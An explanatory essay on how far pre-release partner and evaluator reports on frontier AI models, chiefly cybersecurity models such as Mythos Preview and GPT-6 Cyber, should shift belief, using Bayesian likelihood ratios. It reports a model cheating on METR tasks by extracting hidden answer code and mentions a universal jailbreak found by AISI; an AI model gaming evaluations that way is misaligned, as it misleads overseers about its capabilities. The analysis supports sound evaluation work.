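# How much evidential weight pre-release partner testing of frontier models deserves

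## Who tests a model before release, and what they publish

On April 21, 2026, Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, announced in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the browser's newest version fixed 271 security flaws. His team had found them with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the public could not use. The team had been scanning Firefox with AI models since February, and an older Anthropic model had led to 22 security fixes. Holley judged the new model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, and Mozilla had so far seen no category of flaw that humans can find but the model cannot.

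Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and people had argued since then over whether the model was a real turning point or an ordinary improvement surrounded by hype. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) treated the Firefox figure as important data for that argument. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary and agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can get fixes to users quickly. Some of his readers were less sure. One asked how many of the flaws an ordinary attacker could exploit. Another wondered how many reports the team had thrown out before it arrived at 271, and whether a conventional audit would have found about as many. Mozilla knows its own code, so it is well placed to say that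 the flaws were real. But Holley was writing about the security of Firefox, which is a slightly different question from what the model can do.

Mozilla's work is an example of partner testing. The developer (the company that trained the model) picks an outside organisation with which it has a commercial or working relationship, and that organisation uses the model before general release. Most published reports of partner testing concern cybersecurity, where developers have withheld some of their strongest models from the public and given them to defenders first.

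### The vocabulary of a security report

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. An *exploit* is working code that uses a vulnerability, and writing one can take a lot of work even after the flaw is found.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to look for flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found that V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a web page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might treat the position as inside the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The attacker would generally need another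 flaw to get out of the walled-off area in which V8 keeps such memory. The model also found a flaw of that kind, which an attacker could combine with the first to form an *exploit chain*.

OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the conversion flaw and labelled it CVE-2026-15903 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its severity rating, which reflects how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, is "high", usually the second-highest of four levels, below "critical".

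A model's raw output goes through *triage* before it becomes an entry like that one. Somebody discards the false positives (reports of flaws that don't exist) and decides how serious the remaining flaws are. This is slow. By June, Anthropic was describing verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in security work, now that models could find so many (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

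A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved during training, which may differ from the version the developer later releases. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its output. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reported that sophisticated harnesses were drawing increasingly strong capabilities out of existing models by using more computing power on each task. *Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a user.

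### Four kinds of tester

The developer tests a model first and has the most access to it. It holds every checkpoint, can switch off its own safeguards, and sets its own computing budget. It publishes its results in announcements and in a *system card*, a document that reports the developer's own tests of a model. For example, when Anthropic launched its partner programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that its staff had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days. It gave technical details for some of those that the software's maintainers had patched. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

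Outsiders can sometimes check such claims against public records. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. He found a patch dated March 25, and the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

Partner firms are invited by the developer or apply to it, and either way they need its approval. They receive the model, often with free usage and looser safeguards, and mostly use it on software they own or protect. What they publish varies widely. Mozilla's post is one of the more substantial examples, with a count and a browser release that anyone can inspect. Much more often, a partner publishes only a few sentences from an executive in the developer's own announcement. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for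 Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) contains four such statements, from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, and Intel's is mainly about a future partnership. On a page for prospective partners, OpenAI quotes an Akamai executive who is "excited to evaluate" how the company might use the technology. Neither Intel's statement nor Akamai's reports a test. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps came closer in August, when he said that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort, but he did not say what the work was.

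Independent evaluators are private organisations that mainly test models and do not sell or build on the model they are testing. The best known is METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete. The developer still decides which evaluators see a model early. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. For GPT‑5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and some of its own results, and the evaluators applied their own methods. Those testing the model on cybersecurity and biology got it both with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Several evaluators have published their own reports, including METR and the security company Irregular on GPT‑5 and Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1. OpenAI reviewed each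 of these reports before publication.

OpenAI counts that kind of independent evaluation as one of three forms of outside assessment. The second is methodology review, in which outsiders examine the developer's experiment without repeating it. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anybody can download, because testing whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous took large-scale training runs that few organisations outside the big AI companies could carry out. The reviewers read the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. The third form is expert probing. OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and then to score how far its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI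 distinguishes these three forms from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards to see whether they hold. It also took applications from individual safety researchers until January 2025, under a scheme described in its *Early access for safety testing*.

Customers who try a model early on their own work are not on this list. In August OpenAI presented the experiences of its "trusted customer partners" separately from its benchmark results, which seems right.

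The main government institutes that test models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments set up these institutes and direct their work, but a developer normally has to hand over an unreleased model before anyone can test it. For example, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that both institutes received GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. An institute can publish findings under its own name, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, AISI confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on a network without human help.

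### Using a model and measuring one

Firefox provides an example of each. Mozilla's engineers used the model to look for flaws in their own browser. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes taking flaws that the older Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and measuring how often each model could turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

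Anthropic's experiment has fixed tasks and a definition of success, and a second model can take the same test. The difference between their scores is therefore evidence about the models, provided the tester gave both the same tools and the same number of tries. Mozilla's scan has none of these features. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contained, so the 271 can't be compared with a total, and the figure depends on the engineers and the hours they put in as well as on the model.

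Partners test a model on real software, so there is no answer key that could have leaked into its training data, and the people who judge the findings have to live with the fixes. A set test, by contrast, can precisely measure performance on a task that matters to no one. The two kinds of evidence serve different purposes, and it is a mistake to read a partner's account of a useful tool as a measurement of what the tool can do.

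### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on April 7, 2026, and named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

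Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so its partners would be the only outside users for the time being. Their reports are more valuable because the public cannot try the model, but they are also harder to check for the same reason.

In May, after pressure from lawmakers and others, Anthropic loosened the programme's rules so that members could share important findings with outsiders (Quartz, 2026). On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

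Glasswing has since merged into Anthropic's larger Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards on several of the company's current models for security professionals who prove who they are. Anthropic said on October 6 that Glasswing members would move to the program's top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organisations that stage authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers the testing of systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government review each application for Specialized Access together.

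### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on February 5, describes a scheme in which users who verify their identity face fewer obstacles when they do security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift in emphasis from restricting what models can do to checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In April OpenAI began to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and named 17 participating organisations. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners.

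By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI illustrated with a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT‑5.5 refused to write a working exploit. GPT‑5.5 with trusted access wrote one but would not run it against a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber wrote one and ran it. OpenAI said GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT‑5.5 but not much more capable. A partner who gets further with it may therefore be seeing fewer refusals rather than more skill.

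On May 11 OpenAI grouped these models with its code-scanning tool and a network of partner firms under the name Daybreak. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* presented Daybreak as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI now describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber program. In August it introduced the program's two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialised research and authorised attacks. On an internal set of requests for advanced security work, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. The general model GPT‑5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% under Blue access and 1.5% without that access.

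Some members also sell what they build with the models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists 16 firms in a separate partner programme that lets them put OpenAI's models into their own products and services. They include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Sophos.

A firm can belong to Daybreak without testing models before release. Many members use a model that anyone can buy, with some of the safeguards removed, and only some see a model early or use one that OpenAI keeps off general sale. GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5, is one of the restricted models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch, it went first to a limited number of Red customers, out of the "thousands" of security professionals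 OpenAI counts in Daybreak.

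## How far a report should change a reader's mind

In March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an Anthropic spokesperson called the company's new model "a step change" in AI performance. Nolan (2026) reported the remark in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, after a data leak revealed that the model existed. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6.

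Nobody has said how large a step or a leap has to be, so no result in a partner's report could show that there wasn't one. To check either phrase, the reader first has to replace it with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the model finds severe flaws in well-tested code at ten times its predecessor's rate".

Each part of that claim needs a precise definition. "Severe" could mean flaws that people, rather than the model itself, have rated high or critical. "Well-tested" could mean code that security teams have searched for years, such as a browser's. The rate could be flaws per hour of an engineer's time or per dollar of computing, and these may give different answers. Once the reader has defined these terms, it's easy to describe a result that would disprove the claim. For example, a team might run both models on the same code with the same tools and budget, and the new one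 might find only three times as many severe flaws.

The figure of ten comes from the partners. In May, Anthropic said several of them had reported that their rate of finding bugs had increased more than tenfold. That is close to the sharpened claim, but it compares each partner's rate with its own earlier rate, and the partner may not have been using the older model then.

### The likelihood ratio

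A report is evidence for a claim if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the report's probability if the claim is true divided by the report's probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise the reader's confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

Suppose a single partner tests a model and has promised to publish whatever it finds. If the claim is true, the partner has a 0.8 probability of getting a strong result, rather than 1, because it may have little time or unusually clean code. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.1, since the partner could be lucky or count generously. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, which is 8. These numbers and the ones below are only illustrative.

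Bayes' rule uses the likelihood ratio to update a reader's belief, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.3 before seeing the report starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives new odds of about 3.43. Dividing the new odds by the new odds plus one converts them back to a probability of 3.43/4.43, or about 0.77.

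A reader's conclusion depends heavily on their starting probability, or *prior*. A report that multiplies the odds by 8 takes a sceptic from 0.1 to 0.47 and a more sympathetic reader from 0.5 to 0.89, so the two still disagree. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) points out that someone who starts at exactly 0 or 1 will never move, however many reports arrive.

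The figure of 0.1 is an average, because a claim of tenfold improvement can be false in many ways. The new model might be five times as good as its predecessor, or hardly better at all. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that the improvement is fivefold, in which case a partner gets a strong result with probability 0.4. In the other 80% of cases there is little improvement, and the probability is 0.025. These average to 0.1. But a strong result is 32 times as likely if the improvement is tenfold as it is if there is little improvement, and only twice as likely as it is if the improvement is fivefold. So a partner's report can be good evidence that a model has improved a lot but poor evidence of how much.

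Many of the statements that partners provide for a developer's announcement have a likelihood ratio close to 1. An executive who is pleased with the partnership would probably supply a friendly quotation whether or not the model was ten times better than the last one. If the probability of a friendly quotation is 0.9 when the model is that much better and 0.8 when it isn't, the ratio is about 1.1, and a reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.3 moves to 0.33.

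### One report out of fifty

The ratio of 8 applies only if the reader knew in advance which partner would report, and readers usually don't know this. Mythos Preview, for example, went to what Anthropic called "roughly 50 initial partners", and most readers heard results from only a few.

Suppose that 50 partners test a model, the developer picks one that got a strong result, and the reader sees only that partner's report. The reader has learned only that at least one of the 50 partners got a strong result. If the claim is true, this is practically certain. If the claim is false, each partner has a 0.9 chance of not getting a strong result, so the chance that none of them gets one is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.995. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.005, which raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to 0.301.

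The report itself may be word for word the same as in the earlier example. It has lost nearly all its value because of 49 other tests that the reader never saw. The loss sets in quickly as the number of partners grows:

| Partners who tested | Chance of at least one strong result if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of one picked report | New probability, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
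| 1 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.30 |

When a developer can choose among partners' reports, ordinary successes become nearly worthless as evidence, but a much rarer success can still be strong evidence. Suppose a partner broke into a product that skilled people had attacked for years without success, and that the probability of this is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false. If the reader had that partner in mind beforehand, the likelihood ratio would be 50. If the developer picks the report from 50 partners, the ratio is still about 19, because even 50 attempts with a mediocre model would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

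A statement about the whole group of partners is harder to cherry-pick than a single partner's result. Anthropic, for example, wrote that most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws. The reader still has to trust Anthropic's summary of what its partners found.

### Partners who publish nothing

Now suppose the partners decide for themselves whether to publish. Every partner with a strong result publishes it, and no others do. Five reports appear, all favourable.

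About 40 of the 50 partners should have had a strong result if the claim were true, and about five if it were false. Five glowing reports are therefore what a reader should expect from a false claim. The calculated odds against the claim are more than a trillion trillion to one, which is too extreme to believe because the calculation assumes that the partners' results are independent and that every successful partner was certain to publish. But the reports still count against the claim. On these assumptions, they would start to favour it only if there were at least 21 of them.

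Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models this kind of inference with a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't lie about them, and a buyer who decides how much to buy. When each responds as well as he can to the other's behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything that bears on the decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

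Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain why this happens in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. Customers can't tell silent firms apart, so they treat them all the same. The best of the silent firms then gains by publishing. Once it does, the next best gains by publishing too, and this continues until only the worst firm has no reason to publish, which makes silence a sign of bad news.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A developer's announcement that quotes four partners resembles this case. A cautious reader would assume that no other partner said anything more favourable than the weakest of the four quotations, unless the developer seems to have chosen the partners for their fame.

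In practice people aren't this suspicious. Jin and colleagues had 324 volunteers play a game in which one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, players should reveal every number above 1, and silence should lead to a guess of 1. About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. This earned them more because their partners guessed too high.

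Over 45 rounds, the volunteers' behaviour came to match the theory only in the version where they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Readers of partner reports rarely get feedback like this. The silent partners' results may never come out, so a reader who interprets silence too favourably has little chance to learn from the mistake.

However, silence doesn't always mean there was a bad result. Milgrom's argument works only if the buyer knows that the salesman is holding something back, and it leaves aside the case in which the buyer can't tell how many facts the salesman has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one with nothing to report, so buyers judge silence less harshly than they otherwise would. The same ambiguity arises when a partner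 receives a model but never tests it properly.

A partner with an excellent result may also be unable to publish it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an assessor's findings, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), none of 12 AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators report without suppression. Security firms also stay silent because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so a partner with hundreds of unpatched flaws has more to withhold than one with none. By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic gave this convention as its reason for not describing its partners' findings in full.

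Restrictions like these can turn the five reports from evidence against the claim into evidence for it. If only one in ten partners with a strong result is free to publish, the reader should expect about four reports when the claim is true and an average of half a report when it is false. Five reports would then favour the claim by about 1,200 to 1. Five favourable reports out of 50 partners support the claim if less than about 29% of successful partners publish, and count against it if more do. A reader who has no idea how many partners were free to publish therefore can't tell whether the five reports support the claim.

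### Reports that echo one another

How much a second favourable report adds depends on whether the second partner reached its view independently. Two reports are independent in the strict sense needed here if, given that the claim is true, one partner's result doesn't change the probability of the other's, and the same holds given that the claim is false. The likelihood ratios of independent reports can be multiplied. Two reports with a ratio of 8 each have a combined ratio of 64, which raises a reader's probability that the claim is true from 0.3 to 0.96.

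Partners often aren't fully independent of one another. One firm's researchers may have read another's blog post before writing their own, or both firms may be relying on the developer's briefing. They may also share methods. In May, Anthropic mentioned that it and its partners had built and shared custom instructions for the model. If those instructions led the model to report flaws that weren't there, several partners could make the same mistake.

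Suppose the second partner has a 50% chance of simply repeating the first partner's report. If the claim is true, the probability of a second favourable report is 0.5 (the partner repeats the first) plus 0.5 × 0.8 (it does its own work and succeeds), or 0.9. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.5 plus 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6 instead of 8. The two reports together have a ratio of about 13 instead of 64, and the reader's probability that the claim is true ends at 0.85. Four more such reports would together raise the odds slightly less than one independent report.

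News coverage is the extreme case. Ten articles that repeat Mozilla's count of Firefox flaws carry the evidence of only one report, so seeing the count again should not change a reader's mind further.

A second partner who disagrees with the first can't have been copying, so the second report deserves full weight without the discount, even if the same partner's agreement would have been worth very little. If the first report is favourable, the probability of an unfavourable second report is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it is false. The ratio is 0.22, the same as for an unfavourable report from a fully independent partner.

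### Partners as partly reliable witnesses

So far, each partner has had one fixed chance of getting a strong result when the claim is true and another when it is false. Haenni and Hartmann treat this as one of several ways to model witnesses, experts and instruments that are right only some of the time. In another model, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the reader doesn't know which. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a favourable report with some fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true.

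This second model makes it easier to think about a friendly partner. Suppose the reader is 70% confident that a partner is reliable, and thinks an unreliable one would give a favourable report a third of the time. If the claim is true, the probability of a favourable report is 0.7 plus a third of 0.3, or 0.8. If the claim is false, the probability is a third of 0.3, or 0.1. These are the same probabilities as before, so the ratio is again 8.

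Now suppose that the partner, when it is unreliable, praises every model it gets. The two probabilities become 1 and 0.3, and their ratio falls to 3.3. The reader is as confident as before that the partner is reliable, but an unreliable partner's praise no longer depends on chance.

Criticism from such a partner would be much more informative. If an unreliable partner would praise every model, a bad report can only have come from a reliable one and is conclusive. More realistically, an unreliable partner might praise nine models out of ten, and an unfavourable report would then count against the claim by about 24 to 1. A disappointing result deserves to be taken seriously when the company publishing it sells products built on the model.

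A report should also change how reliable the reader thinks the partner is. The partner in the earlier example has a 0.70 probability of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, it gives a favourable report a third of the time. If this partner supports a surprising claim to which the reader gave a probability of only 0.05, the claim's probability rises to 0.30. But the probability that the partner is reliable falls to 0.26, because the report is now more likely to have come from a careless partner than a reliable one. If a second partner of the same kind independently reports the same thing, the claim's probability rises to 0.77, and the probability that the first partner is reliable rises back to 0.67.

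Agreement is especially convincing when the reports are odd. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) describe in *Testimony* how an implausible report from several independent witnesses can sometimes inspire more confidence than a plausible one, because unreliable witnesses are unlikely to give the same strange answer by chance. Two partners who both write that a model is a big improvement may simply be repeating what everyone says. But suppose that two partners who haven't been in touch both report that the model is excellent at finding one unusual kind of flaw and hopeless at another. If an unreliable partner were equally likely to give any of 20 such descriptions, two unreliable partners would agree only one time in 20. Specific details, including unflattering ones, are therefore worth looking for in a partner's report.

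Haenni and Hartmann assume that the sources are independent and all of the same kind, and acknowledge that this may seem too idealised. Testing partners are clearly not all of the same kind. A browser maker searching its own code and a bank trying out a new tool differ in their skills and in what they want from the developer, so each needs its own ratio.

### Where the numbers come from

Readers have to supply the numbers for this method themselves. Researchers have measured how often many medical tests give false positives, but partner testing is too new to have such a record. A reader who writes down 0.8 and 0.1 is therefore making an informed guess at best.

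Forensic scientists have argued about a similar difficulty. Experts at many forensic laboratories summarise their findings as a likelihood ratio, which a juror is supposed to combine with a prior. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that a likelihood ratio is personal to whoever works it out, and that Bayesian theory doesn't justify passing one person's ratio to another. In an earlier version of the paper, they use a glass evidence case to show how much the conclusion can vary between sets of assumptions that fit the known facts. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, reply that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of how forensic scientists use the ratio.

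Readers of partner reports can avoid most of this dispute by estimating the ratio themselves instead of borrowing one from a developer or a commentator. The point about assumptions still stands, and the best response is to try several values. In the first example, the new probability was 0.77, assuming a 0.1 chance of a strong result when the claim is false. If that chance is 0.05, the new probability is 0.87. At 0.2 it is 0.63, and at 0.4 it is 0.46. A security manager who would bring forward a round of patching at any of these probabilities needs no further analysis, but one who would act at 0.77 and not at 0.46 needs to know more about how the partner got its result.

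Readers who can't settle on a prior can do without one. Haenni and Hartmann show how to calculate a lower and an upper figure for the claim, and treat the gap between the two as a measure of ignorance. This is more honest than inventing a prior, but readers still have to estimate how reliable the partner is.

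## What the tester was given: model version, safeguards, time and tools

The worked examples so far use a 0.8 chance that a partner gets a strong result if the claim about the model is true. In practice, that chance depends on the test. A team with only a week and a model that refuses half its requests will miss things that a better-equipped team would find.

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a model can break into a certain kind of system without help. If the claim is true, a thorough test has a 0.9 chance of showing it and a rushed test has a 0.3 chance. If the claim is false, either test has a 0.01 chance of producing an apparent success that survives checking. These numbers are again only illustrative. After a success, the probability rises to 0.99 if the test was thorough and 0.97 if it was rushed, so the quality of the test hardly matters. After a failure,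 it falls to 0.09 if the test was thorough, but only to 0.41 if it was rushed.

A verified success shows that the model has the capability, however limited the test, but a failure after a short or shallow test is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the risk of missing a dangerous capability as a main reason to give outside evaluators more access. It adds that evaluators with more time are less likely to overstate what a model can do, because they can repeat their tests.

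Somebody has to verify the success, and this is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, although OpenAI had supplied the final version of the model, its reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness.

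### Which version, and with which safeguards

A success on an early checkpoint, or on a model without its safeguards, may not reflect the product customers get. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT‑5.5, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT‑4.5. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those first launched.

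Some partners don't say clearly which model they used. An executive at Dragos, an industrial security company, said the company had put "a frontier model" on a mock power plant network, where the model found two unknown flaws in engineering software. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) attributes the discovery to GPT‑6 Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the Dragos tests used "cyber-permissive Daybreak Red models", which could also mean the older GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.

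Safeguards can change a score completely. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of GPT‑6 Astra with extra training for security work, completed 95% of the tasks. Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, so its score of zero doesn't measure its skill. It is more useful to compare the models on other tasks that Astra did attempt, and OpenAI says GPT‑6 Cyber did better on most of those too.

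To keep refusals out of the results, a developer can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or provide a *helpful-only* model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Results from such a model indicate what an attacker could do after stealing it or getting around its safeguards, but they overstate what an ordinary customer could do.

A test of a model's safeguards goes out of date as soon as the developer changes them. Experts at the UK institute AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5, meaning a method that gets past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that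 the fix worked. The fix gave no reason to doubt AISI's separate finding that the model was very good at cyberattacks.

### How long the test lasted

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, suggests giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. Documented tests have usually been shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so exact figures are worth checking against the original sources.

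| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT‑4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT‑5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
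| GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (April 2–9) |

METR's work on GPT‑5 is among the best documented. METR received a first checkpoint on July 10 and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the launch. Many evaluators have never said how long they had, so the documented cases may not be typical.

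Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They can try basic prompts and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests, build tools for the particular model or rerun tests that went wrong. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 12 days before the launch. It expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. A reader who knows only that Apollo raised no alarm about Opus 4.6 might be wrongly reassured.

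A longer test gives the developer more time to change the model, and after 20 days the evaluator's version may no longer resemble the released one. A report on a long test therefore needs to state whether anyone rechecked the main results on the final version.

Since the spring, some testers have had much more time and others none. AISI received no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In November, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months, the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

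### How hard the tester tried

*Elicitation* is a tester's use of prompts, tools and computing budget to get the best performance from a model. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak.

One way to judge a computing budget is to see whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. When METR tested GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, it set its highest budget up to that time, 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each attempt at a task. The model gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the result.

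The number of attempts matters too, especially for rare successes. Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and a tester who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance. An attacker with enough money can keep trying, so a tester who stops at 100 could easily miss a real danger. Developers sometimes limit how many requests an evaluator can send. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that the outside evaluators of its o3 model had higher limits than the public.

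Harnesses can make just as large a difference. Using its own harness, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Using OpenAI's Codex harness, it estimated less than an hour, although it couldn't run exactly the same tasks with both. METR suspects that OpenAI built Codex for slightly different kinds of work. If METR had used only Codex, its readers would have thought the model much less capable.

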